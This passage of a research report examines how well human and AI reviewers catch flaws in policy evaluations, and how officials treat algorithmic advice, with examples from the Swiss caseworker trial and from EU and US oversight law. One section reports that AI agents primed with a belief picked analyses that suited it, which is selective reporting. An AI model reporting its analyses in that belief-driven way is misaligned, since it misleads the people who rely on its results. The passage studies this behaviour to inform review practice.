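| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flawed ones sent back | Sound ones sent back | Flawed share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 8 | 8 | 14% |
| 40% | 40% | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| 80% | 10% | 16 | 8 | 5% |
| 80% | 60% | 16 | 48 | 11% |

The first two groups have the same detection rate, but the second does no better than flagging evaluations at random. The last group finds twice as many flawed evaluations as the first, but three-quarters of the evaluations it sends back are sound. Analysts who get reviews like that will probably start to ignore them.

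The result also depends on what share of the evaluations were flawed before review. If half were, 40% of the evaluations passed by the reviewers in the first row would be flawed.

### An experiment with 103 teams

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on how well researchers check published work. The 288 participants ranged from master's students to professors and included researchers from outside universities. They worked in 103 teams on 12 studies from economics, political science and psychology. The organisers used real coding errors that they had already found in published studies and kept secret.

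The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of three groups. Teams in the first group used no AI, those in the second could use ChatGPT as they liked, and those in the third had to work through ChatGPT and rely on its guidance. Teams in the third group weren't supposed to read the article or look at the code and data themselves, although the organisers had to trust them to comply.

Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors and propose two further analyses to test the study's conclusions. The organisers called an error major if it could in theory affect the claims under test, for example by changing the outcome variable. The brackets below show rough 95% intervals, calculated from the published standard deviations (which the paper labels as standard errors).

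| | No AI | AI help | Mainly guiding AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 (0.41 to 1.59) | 1.40 (0.55 to 2.25) | 0.69 (0.13 to 1.24) |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 (0.79 to 2.61) | 0.74 (0.36 to 1.13) | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.42) |

The researchers then adjusted for differences between events, software and teams. Compared with teams that used no AI, teams with AI help found 1.02 fewer major errors (95% interval 0.30 to 1.74 fewer), and teams guiding an AI found 1.34 fewer (0.66 to 2.02 fewer). Neither group differed significantly from the teams without AI in the number of minor errors found. Teams with AI help found 0.31 more minor errors (0.46 fewer to 1.08 more), and teams guiding an AI found 0.33 fewer (1.03 fewer to 0.37 more).

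The evidence that AI help led teams to find fewer major errors is weaker than the adjusted interval suggests, because the difference was only just significant before adjustment (p = 0.049) and much of the advantage of working without AI came from teams that used the statistical package Stata.

On average, teams missed 85% of the known errors in their study. The adjusted differences between groups imply that teams missed about 78% without AI, 82% with AI help and 93% when guiding an AI. The teams without AI missed that many even though they had research training, the original code and most of a working day.

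Teams also reported an average of 0.68 errors that weren't real, compared with 1.9 that were. If the organisers counted these separately, about a quarter of all reported errors were false alarms. The number of false alarms did not differ significantly between the groups, but the intervals are wide. The paper doesn't report how often teams found fault with an error-free study, so it gives no false-alarm rate in the strict sense.

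The experiment can't show why teams with AI help found fewer major errors. They may have relied on ChatGPT when they should have read the code themselves. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that skilled programmers may have tried harder when they worked without AI and the responsibility was theirs alone. Every participant could become a co-author regardless of how the team performed, so nobody had a financial reason to keep looking. Government reviewers may have stronger incentives but less time.

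### How far the result applies to newer AI models

The teams used ChatGPT between February and November 2024, mainly with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI and its competitors have since released much more capable models, so the results for teams guiding an AI are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Brodeur and colleagues describe the 37% reproduction rate as a lower bound.

There is some evidence that newer models are better reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three criteria 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper.

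That comparison may favour the AI, because the researchers limited it to five criticisms per paper, whereas the human reviews averaged 8.8. An AI that reports only its five best points will look more accurate than a person who also mentions minor ones. The scientists judged only the criticisms that reviewers had made, and nobody knew how many flaws the papers contained, so the study can't show what share of the flaws reviewers found.

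It is harder to say whether AI help would still reduce the number of major errors people find, because that depends on how people use the model. A better model will point out more errors, but a team that trusts it more may check less of the work itself. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with current models to find out which effect is larger.

### Opposite answers that both pass review

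Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied a problem that reviewers can miss even when the code is correct. They used AI agents (language models that can write and run code over many steps) to analyse data on four disputed questions. One was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Some agents' instructions included a paragraph stating the belief that it does, while other agents' instructions stated the opposite belief. The researchers told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any of them to reach a particular conclusion.

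Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. With 20 agents for each belief on each question, the experiment produced 160 reports. On immigration, agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects. Their estimates of how much welfare support changes for each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. Human research teams with opposing views had previously analysed the same survey data, and their estimates differed by 2.8 points.

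The two groups of agents got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results then diverged. When a simple model showed a negative association, agents with the anti-immigration belief treated it as a finding, while agents with the pro-immigration belief attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them. The pro-immigration agents were also more likely than the anti-immigration agents to measure immigration by new arrivals rather than by the total number of immigrants. Analyses using arrivals tended to give positive results, and those using totals tended to give negative ones. When choosing a final result from those they had already produced, agents tended to pick one that suited their belief.

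Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real relationship with welfare support. The two groups still differed by 0.8 percentage points. Some of the original gap arose because agents measured immigration differently and so answered slightly different questions. But a similar gap appeared when the researchers made every agent estimate the same quantity.

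Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field judged 40 of the reports, chosen at random within each question and belief. Three reviewers checked each report for methodological errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy, without knowing that an AI had written it. At least two of the three found no such error in 31 of the 40 reports, or 78% (95% interval about 63% to 88%), including reports from both sides of each question.

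The reviewers often disagreed with one another. Their agreement score was 0.30, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The score is

$$\text{AC1}=\frac{P_a-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=2\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $P_a$ is the share of cases in which two reviewers agree and $\pi$ is the share of analyses they pass. The average pass rate was 69%, which makes $P_e$ about 0.43. A score of 0.30 therefore means that two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60% of the time.

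The reviewers did barely better than chance. If each had passed 69% of the reports at random, two reviewers would have agreed 57% of the time, and a majority of three would have passed 77% of the reports. These figures are rough, because the reviewers rated only 40 reports and may have had different pass rates. But they suggest a majority vote provided little information about which analyses were better.

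Other kinds of review produce similar disagreement. Kim and colleagues describe two tests at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Nobody had planted errors in those reports, so the 78% pass rate is not evidence that reviewers missed any. The reviewers also saw only a summary of each analysis, which described its outcome, sample, controls and statistical method. They had no code to check for programming mistakes and no record of the other 99 models.

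### Why an analysis that passes can still mislead

Suppose an analyst tries 100 defensible ways of estimating the effect of a training course. Most give about 1 percentage point, but a few give 8 or more, and she reports one that gives exactly 8. A reviewer checks the sample, the controls and the code, and correctly finds no errors in that analysis. The reported estimate will still mislead the minister about what the data show.

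A p-value doesn't reveal this problem, because it treats the analysis as fixed and considers how the result might vary with new data. Miao and colleagues propose a complementary measure, the m-value, which treats the data as fixed and considers how the result varies with the choice of analysis. If $t_0$ is the reported result and $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn from the acceptable ones, then

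$$m=2\min\{P(T\le t_0),\,P(T\ge t_0)\}.$$

If two of the analyst's 100 estimates are 8 or higher, the m-value of the reported estimate is $2\times0.02=0.04$. The reviewer can then see that the estimate is unusually high compared with the alternatives.

For the immigration question, the researchers collected 4,392 analyses that had passed an AI review. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the typical confidence interval of a single analysis. The choice of analysis therefore created more uncertainty than the limited sample did, but an ordinary confidence interval includes only the uncertainty from the sample.

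The researchers also compared the agents' analyses with 897 estimates by 42 human teams. Of the human estimates, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if people had chosen at random from the agents' analyses. Among statistically significant human estimates, the share was 40%. Miao and colleagues interpret this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. But selective reporting may not explain all of the difference, because about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and some of those may have been good choices.

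An unusual estimate can also be the only correct one. In the jobseeker example, suppose 99 analysts use the file that omits recent work and estimate that the course lowers employment by 14 points. One analyst obtains the missing employment records and correctly estimates a gain of 10 points. Her estimate has an m-value of 0.02, while the wrong ones look typical. A low m-value is therefore a reason to find out why an analysis differs from the others, but not a sufficient reason to reject it.

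Besides pre-registration, an agency can ask the analyst for a log of every model she ran. The log matters more now that trying many models is quick and cheap. In this experiment, each AI agent took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68 to produce 100 models and a report. A reviewer can use the same tools to see what other reasonable analyses would have found.

### Planted errors in medical papers

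In a trial reported in 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted, then sent it to reviewers. The 221 reviewers who responded commented on an average of two of the eight, and 16% of them found none.

Sara Schroter and colleagues later sent 607 of the journal's reviewers three papers describing randomised trials, each with nine major errors planted in it. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper, or about 29%. Some reviewers then received training, but it made little difference. Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, which breaks the identification assumption of a trial. Those who recommended rejecting the papers found more errors than those who didn't.

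These detection rates of 25% and 29% are close to the roughly 22% for teams without AI in the 2024 experiment. The tasks were quite different, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But none of the three results supports the assumption that a qualified reviewer will find most of the serious errors in a paper.

### Planted errors and AI reviewers

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI systems. Some errors were altered passages and others were deleted ones, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst found 30. The study included no human reviewers, so it can't show whether the best system found more errors than a person would.

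It also can't show how many of the systems' other criticisms were false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, or about 51 per paper. Some of the other comments may describe real weaknesses in the original papers, but Litvak did not check whether they did. He also used a language model to decide whether comments matched the planted errors, and checked only some of its decisions by hand.

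Different systems found different errors, and together they found 93. But to benefit from this improvement, someone has to read all the comments. The 11 systems in the main results made 3,641 comments, an average of 364 per paper, including duplicates.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and measured both missed errors and false alarms. The best system for astrophysics found 71% of the errors in those papers, and the best for machine learning found 81%. Given the same instructions, three leading language models differed by about 50 percentage points, so an agency can't assume that one AI reviewer is as good as another.

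Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on unaltered copies of the papers. But the researchers judged each criticism separately, so a system that makes 20 clear criticisms of each sound paper and is wrong about 5% of them will still average one false alarm per paper.

A careful reader could locate these errors in the text. Examples include a wrong sign in an equation and percentages that add up to more than 100. A similar test with policy evaluations would show whether AI can find inconsistent figures, but not whether it can recognise a bad comparison group.

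*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that problem. The researchers wrote a short, fictional evaluation of an environmental policy that used difference-in-differences. They then made 11 versions, each with one flaw in one part of the design or reporting, such as the comparison group or policies that started at the same time. Their main system, ARGUS, uses GPT-4o and first searches the evaluation for passages about each part.

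| Method | Flaws found, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Search for key words | 2 |
| ARGUS: find relevant passages, then assess them | 8 |
| One request to assess the whole paper on every topic | 9 |
| A separate request for each topic, with the whole paper | 11 |

None of the methods raised a false alarm on the topic in question when the paper was sound, but they had only 11 opportunities to do so, and the result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 26%. The system was much less reliable on real papers. In a test on five economics papers, it gave a higher risk rating than two human annotators did in 25 of the 33 assessments it completed.

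The way researchers plant an error can also determine the result. In an early version of this test, the flawed papers contained the exact phrases that the keyword detector searched for, and it found every flaw. After Zhang and colleagues rewrote the flaws in language a real paper might use, the detector found only two.

### Omissions and missing confounders

In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, for example, he had removed the statements about pre-registration and whether the researchers had reported every measure. All three flaws that ARGUS missed were also omissions. Its search found no relevant passage, so it recorded the risk as unknown.

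A missing confounder is harder for reviewers to find than a missing statement about pre-registration. A reviewer who knows the usual reporting rules can notice that the statement is missing, but an evaluation can follow every reporting rule and still leave out why caseworkers chose certain people for a programme.

Reviewers can therefore have a high overall detection rate and still miss most errors of one kind. Suppose that ten of the 20 flawed evaluations in the opening example have coding errors and the other ten have a missing confounder. If reviewers find seven of the coding errors and one of the missing confounders, their overall detection rate is still 40%, but nine of the 12 flawed evaluations that pass have a missing confounder.

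Adding reviewers won't help much if they all read the same report. Two reviewers who each find 40% of flaws would together find 64% if their misses were independent, but they will probably miss the same confounder if neither has the caseworker's knowledge. The second reviewer would also raise the combined false-alarm rate from 10% to as much as 19%.

Specific questions may help more. Asking about every topic separately uncovered all 11 flaws, including the omissions. An agency could similarly require each report to explain how people came to receive the policy, and send it back if the answer is missing. The reviewer could then see where the analyst has provided no evidence, but not whether the explanation is complete.

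Reviewers need information from outside a report to find some of its errors. Zubeldia and colleagues found that such information helped when they tested their own AI reviewer, which always retrieves the papers that an article cites. In astrophysics articles, it found 47% of the planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning articles, possibly because the language models already knew that literature. None of these studies tested whether talking to caseworkers helps reviewers in a similar way.

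### The experiment that is missing

There appears to be no published experiment in which government officials reviewed causal estimates from machine learning that contained planted errors. A trial with Swiss caseworkers involved the right kind of people, but it tested whether they would follow a computer's recommendations. The studies above can stand in for parts of the missing experiment:

| Study | Useful evidence about | Main difference from an official's review |
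|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | Finding real errors with access to code and data | Researchers looked for coding errors, using AI from 2024 |
| Miao and colleagues | Whether experts agree on what is acceptable | No planted errors, and reviewers saw only summaries |
| Medical journal trials | How many serious errors human reviewers miss | Reviewers assessed papers, not policy advice |
| Litvak | Which errors AI systems overlook | No human reviewers and no measure of false alarms |
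| Zubeldia and colleagues | AI detection and false alarms together | Errors in the text of scientific papers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Flaws in a policy evaluation's assumptions | No officials, and one short fictional study |

The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues is the closest match to an internal review by government analysts, who also have code and data. It is a poor guide to what a senior official would find by reading a two-page summary. She would probably find fewer coding errors than the research teams did, because she couldn't see the code. But if she knew the programme well, she might notice a missing confounder that the teams would overlook.

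Researchers could test directly whether officials find errors in causal analyses. They could simulate an employment programme with a known effect and write both a sound evaluation and several flawed ones. They would randomly assign these to officials and ask whether each estimate was fit to use. Some officials would receive only the report, while others could also question an actor playing a caseworker who knew how the office had chosen trainees. If access to the caseworker raised the share of officials who spotted a flaw from 40% to 60%, the researchers would need about 97 officials in each group reviewing a flawed evaluation to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need officials to review sound evaluations, in case access to the caseworker made officials more suspicious of every evaluation.

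## What officials do when an algorithm advises them

*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports a randomised trial in which Swiss caseworkers in 2005 received estimates of how each available programme would affect each client's chances of steady work. They chose the recommended programmes no more often than colleagues who received no estimates. The trial is the closest available test of how officials treat individualised causal estimates.

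### The Swiss trial

The system's name was Statistically Assisted Programme Selection. For every jobseeker, it estimated the number of months in stable work over the next year under each of six to eight options, including no programme for now. A job counted as stable if it lasted at least three months. With $Y(r)$ as the outcome under option $r$, the system's top recommendation for someone with characteristics $x$ was

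$$r^*(x)=\arg\max_r E[Y(r)\mid X=x],$$

the option with the highest expected outcome. These are causal estimates, because they compare what would happen to similar people under different programmes, and they depend on conditional independence. The researchers fitted the models to records of 460,442 people who had registered as jobseekers between 2001 and 2003. A caseworker might see this for one client:

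| Option | Expected months in stable work |
|---|---|
| No programme for now | 6.7 |
| Computer course | 6.1 |
| Further training in own occupation | 5.7 |
| Language course | 4.1 |
| Subsidised employment programme | 3.0 |
| Job search or personality course | 2.7 |

The system also grouped the options by statistical precision. Here it marked the top two as best because it couldn't clearly separate them. The researchers advised caseworkers to pick from the best set, with a slight preference for the highest estimate, but left the choice to them.

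In each of the trial's 21 offices, the researchers randomly gave about half of the regular caseworkers access to the estimates. In total, 146 caseworkers had access and 137 didn't. The researchers didn't randomise individual jobseekers because a caseworker who saw estimates for some clients would probably have applied what she learned to the others. They also left out caseworkers who had said in advance that they didn't want to take part, so the rest should have been more receptive than average.

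Caseworkers with access had 18,713 jobseekers, and those without had 16,677. (J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*, a widely available summary, mistakenly gives these as numbers of caseworkers.) The researchers also calculated recommendations for the second group's clients but kept them hidden. They could then see how often caseworkers would choose a recommended option without knowing about it:

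| Choice within 90 days | With access | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| The top recommendation | 12% | 12% |
| Any option from the best set | 29% | 29% |

Without the control group, an agency might have concluded that caseworkers followed the advice for 29% of their clients. This figure excludes Geneva, where caseworkers hardly ever opened the reports and managers seem to have reassigned staff after the randomisation.

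Caseworkers never opened the report for nearly two-thirds of the jobseekers in the access group. Twenty-one of the 142 caseworkers who had access and saw clients during the trial never opened a report. Use declined slowly over the months.

The reports that caseworkers did open made little visible difference either. Caseworkers opened 37% of the reports, so if opening one had made them 10 percentage points more likely to choose from the best set, the access group's rate would have been about 33%. Behncke and colleagues estimated that opening a report had no effect on this likelihood for people already registered when the trial began and lowered it by 5 points for later arrivals, but neither estimate was significant. The main results omit standard errors, so a reader can't tell how large an effect the trial might have missed.

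Behncke and colleagues ruled out the explanation that caseworkers were already making the choices the system recommended, because the control group's choices looked very different from the recommendations. They suggest instead that caseworkers trusted their own judgement more than the system, or saw it as a threat to their autonomy. A similar Canadian system was never deployed, partly because frontline staff feared for their jobs, and the government deleted its database in 2002.

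Caseworkers may also have wanted something the system didn't measure. In an earlier survey about low-qualified clients, around 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal was to improve the client's personal situation, 35% said long-term work and 25% said finding work quickly. Swiss law gives most weight to finding work quickly and none to personal wellbeing. A caseworker who sent a distressed client on a personality course may have understood the estimates but put the client's wellbeing ahead of the law's priorities.

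### Ignoring advice is not the same as catching a flaw

An agency that sees its staff depart from a computer's advice may conclude that human oversight is working. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 200 are flawed, and gives them to three invented caseworkers:

| Caseworker | Departs from the 800 sound ones | Departs from the 200 flawed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Never opens a report | 568 (71%) | 142 (71%) |
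| Reads and checks each one | 80 (10%) | 120 (60%) |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 |

A caseworker who never opens a report avoids more of the flawed recommendations than a careful one does, but only because she avoids most recommendations. She avoids flawed and sound recommendations at the same rate, so we can't tell from her choices which advice is wrong.

To tell these people apart, an agency needs to record whether each person opened the advice, what they would have chosen without it, and any reason they gave for departing from it. It also needs to know which recommendations were flawed. The Swiss researchers could identify neglect because they logged every visit to the system. But they had no independent way of knowing which recommendations were wrong, so they couldn't tell whether anyone caught a mistake.

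An agency can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome. To test how caseworkers handle causal recommendations, it could give them invented clients and plant errors in the advice, for example by swapping the estimates for two programmes. With real clients, it could toss a coin to decide whose choice to follow whenever the caseworker and the system disagree. If 50% of these clients would find work under the system's choices and 45% under the caseworkers', the agency would need about 1,560 disputed cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison would show whose choices are better on average, but not who is right in any particular case.

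The design of a trial can change how people respond to advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who receive risk scores, and proposes that they respond more when they see scores for a larger share of their cases. In its model, workload and low trust also affect how judges respond. If that model applies to caseworkers, randomising individual Swiss jobseekers could have resulted in even less use of the system.

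Behaviour can also change as people get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose staggering when people gain and lose access to the tool. Comparing people who have had advice for months with people seeing it for the first time would show whether familiarity leads to neglect or to dependence. They also point out that a trial may find no effect because the tool delivered useful advice badly. The Swiss caseworkers got one hour's introduction and had to download each report.

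### How well caseworkers choose on their own

Ignoring the system would have done little harm if caseworkers already matched people to programmes well. Lechner and Smith, in *What is the Value Added by Caseworkers?*, used Swiss records from 1998 to test whether they did. They estimated the programmes' effects for different kinds of jobseekers, then compared caseworkers' allocations with random ones and with a rule that picked the programme with the best estimated effect for each person.

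*What is the value added by caseworkers?* (2005) found that caseworkers' choices led to roughly the same employment rate as random allocation. Statistical rules did substantially better, even when the number of places was limited.

Lechner and Smith offer three possible reasons. Caseworkers may lack the knowledge to predict which programme helps whom, which is plausible because many never find out what happened to former clients. They may be pursuing a different goal, such as giving the most expensive help to the worst-off. Or the federal government's minimum quotas for programme places may have forced them to fill courses that suited few of their clients.

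Confounding could have distorted the statistical rule's estimated gains, as with the assignment rules in Flanders. The 2005 trial could have tested such a rule properly by showing whether people found more work when caseworkers used it. But caseworkers didn't change their choices, so that question is still unanswered.

Behncke and colleagues suggest paying caseworkers a bonus for following the system during a pilot, which would make the comparison possible. In permanent use, the bonus would also reward caseworkers for following bad recommendations, and Behncke and colleagues doubt that it would suit a national system.

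### Deferring too much

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite available information that it is wrong. The opposite tendency, rejecting good advice because it comes from an algorithm, is called algorithm aversion. Nearly all the experiments on either tendency concern forecasts or classifications. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys the research and lists tasks such as predicting reoffending, diagnosing disease and guessing a song's chart position.

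*Bridging the gap*, by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, urges public agencies to consider the difference between forecasts and causal estimates when they choose a model. The difference also matters for oversight, because a causal estimate is harder to check against what an official knows about a person. A counsellor who sees a forecast that a client is at high risk of long-term unemployment may know that he starts a job on Monday, which gives her a clear reason to doubt it. If the model instead estimates that a course would give him two extra months of work, no fact about him would contradict the estimate as clearly.

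Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran the best-known experiments on this subject with public employees. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told it came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In two studies with members of the public and a third with 1,345 civil servants, participants deferred to the algorithm no more than to the expert.

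That result shows only that people did not defer more to advice when they were told it came from an algorithm. They could still defer too much to both sources.

The second study also tested whether people follow advice selectively. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from a person or a computer. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent Dutch scandal had made the officials more alert to discrimination. The tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because they relied on a discriminatory algorithm. If they are right, that alertness may fade as officials forget the scandal.

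Judges' accounts suggest more deference. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports on interviews with American judges who use the Public Safety Assessment, a score that forecasts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Some judges said they concentrated on the details of the case but also that they often deferred to the score. One reported being asked to defer, although the tool's backers say that judges needn't follow its recommendations. Managers can tell an official to defer to a score even when the agency's written policy leaves the decision to her.

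Other professionals resist advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Cadets followed incorrect advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, and the cadets, though better at rejecting incorrect advice, were not similarly willing to accept correct advice. An earlier experiment, described in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), compared 70 national security professionals with 301 lay people. The professionals relied less on algorithmic forecasts, but they heavily discounted all the advice they received, which looks more like general confidence than a judgement about algorithms.

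The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike the Swiss data, this study compares how people respond to sound and flawed advice. But the staff could also check the score against details of the call and the family's records.

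| Study | People | Subject of the advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behncke and colleagues | Swiss caseworkers | Causal estimates | Advice had no visible effect |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Public and civil servants | Forecasts | No extra deference to an algorithm |
| *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* | US judges | Forecasts | Some said they often deferred |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | Cadets and public | Not causal estimates | Rejected good advice more than they followed bad |
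| *Measurement in AI Policy* | Security professionals and public | Forecasts | Professionals discounted advice more |
| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* | Hotline staff | Forecasts | Followed wrong scores less often |

The table doesn't support a general claim that officials either defer to algorithms or ignore them. The hotline study gives some reason to think officials do better when they have information the computer lacks. For a causal estimate, that information could be a caseworker's knowledge of how people came to receive the programme.

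### Explanations that match what people already believe

Agencies often hope that an explanation will help staff judge the advice. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović tested this in six job centres in a European country (*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, 2022). An algorithm forecast each new client's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. Counsellors could keep or change the rating, then scored their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. In three randomly chosen centres, counsellors also saw the six characteristics that had contributed most to the forecast.

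Wan and colleagues worked out which characteristics mattered most to the counsellors from the ratings they gave. There were seven, including age and whether the client received a minimum-income benefit. They then compared cases in which the algorithm's six reasons included at least four of these with cases in which they included none. Their regression implies these average confidence scores:

| | No reasons shown | Reasons shown | Change |
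|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap with counsellors' reasons | 3.88 | 3.63 | −0.25 |
| Overlap of four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 | +0.03 |

The headline effect of 0.284 is the difference between the two changes. Most of it came from counsellors losing confidence when the reasons didn't match their own, since their confidence barely rose when the reasons did match.

Counsellors seem to have judged the forecast partly by whether the reasons for it matched what they already believed. That could help if their beliefs are right, but it could also make them doubt an algorithm that has found something they missed. The study didn't measure whether their final ratings were accurate, so we can't tell which happened more often.

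The result is also less certain than the published significance tests suggest. Wan and colleagues calculated their p-values by shuffling individual observations, but they had randomised whole centres. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a one-sided test based on the actual randomisation could not give a p-value below 5%. But larger overlaps were associated with larger effects, which is some evidence against a chance difference between centres.

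A counsellor may also wrongly assume that the reasons an algorithm gives for a forecast are causes of the outcome it predicts. If the algorithm lists "over 56" as a reason for high risk, that describes how it produced the rating but doesn't establish that age itself keeps the client out of work. A causal forest can lead to a similar mistake, as the couscous split in the Moroccan study shows.

### Prior beliefs and the reading of evidence

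Senior officials usually meet causal estimates in a report or a briefing. Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri, in *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), tested how staff at the World Bank and Britain's aid department read such evidence. Some staff saw a table about whether a skin cream cured a rash, and others saw the same kind of table about whether minimum wages reduced poverty. An invented version shows the trap:

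| | Poverty fell | Poverty rose |
|---|---|---|
| Towns that raised the minimum wage | 200 | 80 |
| Towns that did not | 100 | 20 |

Someone who reads only the first column will think the policy worked, because poverty fell in 200 towns that raised the wage and only 100 that didn't. But those are 71% of the towns that raised it and 83% of those that didn't. An opponent of minimum wages has much more reason than a supporter to work out these percentages, whereas people don't have strong feelings about the skin cream.

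Banuri and colleagues found that staff read the policy data in ways that fitted their political views, although both organisations expect impartial use of evidence. In a further experiment, discussion with colleagues seemed to reduce some of the biases they studied. This supports reviewing estimates in a meeting, provided the participants don't all hold the same view.

Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), studied how policymakers, practitioners and researchers revise their expectations of a programme after seeing a result. The benchmark is Bayes' rule. Suppose an official expects an effect of $m$, with a standard deviation of $s$ to express her uncertainty, and a study estimates $y$ with a standard error of $\sigma$. If both follow a bell curve, her new expectation should be

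$$m+\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(y-m).$$

If she expects a course to raise employment by 4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3, and a study finds 10, then the right revision depends on the study's precision:

| Standard error of the study | Weight on the study | New expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 90% | 9.4 points |
| 3 points | 50% | 7.0 points |
| 6 points | 20% | 5.2 points |

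Vivalt and Coville found that people paid too little attention to this column of standard errors, a bias they call variance neglect. An official who ignored the column entirely would move to 7 points in every row. The Brazilian mayors who gave larger studies too little extra weight made a related mistake.

People also responded more to good news than to bad. Suppose the official gives 50% weight to a result 6 points above her expectation and only 30% to one 6 points below it. Her expectation rises by 3 points after the first result or falls by 1.8 after the second. If both results are equally likely, one study raises her expectation by an average of 0.6 points, even though the evidence is balanced.

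The formula makes no allowance for confounding, so even an official who followed it perfectly could put too much weight on a precise estimate.

### What the law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. The Act also requires agencies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

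The Article also requires that the system's design allow overseers to stay aware of automation bias. It doesn't mention the opposite problem, which is officials ignoring the system's output without considering it. A caseworker who never opened a report could say she was using her right to disregard it.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

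Most policy evaluation probably falls outside that list. A causal forest that estimates a course's average effect for a ministry isn't used to decide anything about a named person. A system like the Swiss one is more likely to be on it, because the list includes AI that assigns people to vocational training institutions, and the exemption for preparatory tasks doesn't cover systems that profile individuals. Courts may have to decide whether a particular recommendation tool is covered, but an agency that turns group estimates into advice about individual clients should expect the duties to apply.

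In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which applies stricter rules to federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those on access to government services. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, train their operators, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing.

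An estimate that only informs a policy debate will usually fall outside this definition too. But if an agency closed a programme mainly because of a causal forest's output, officials could reasonably disagree about whether that output was a principal basis for the decision. A reviewer could not use either set of rules to determine whether the estimate was confounded.

### Green's case against relying on human overseers

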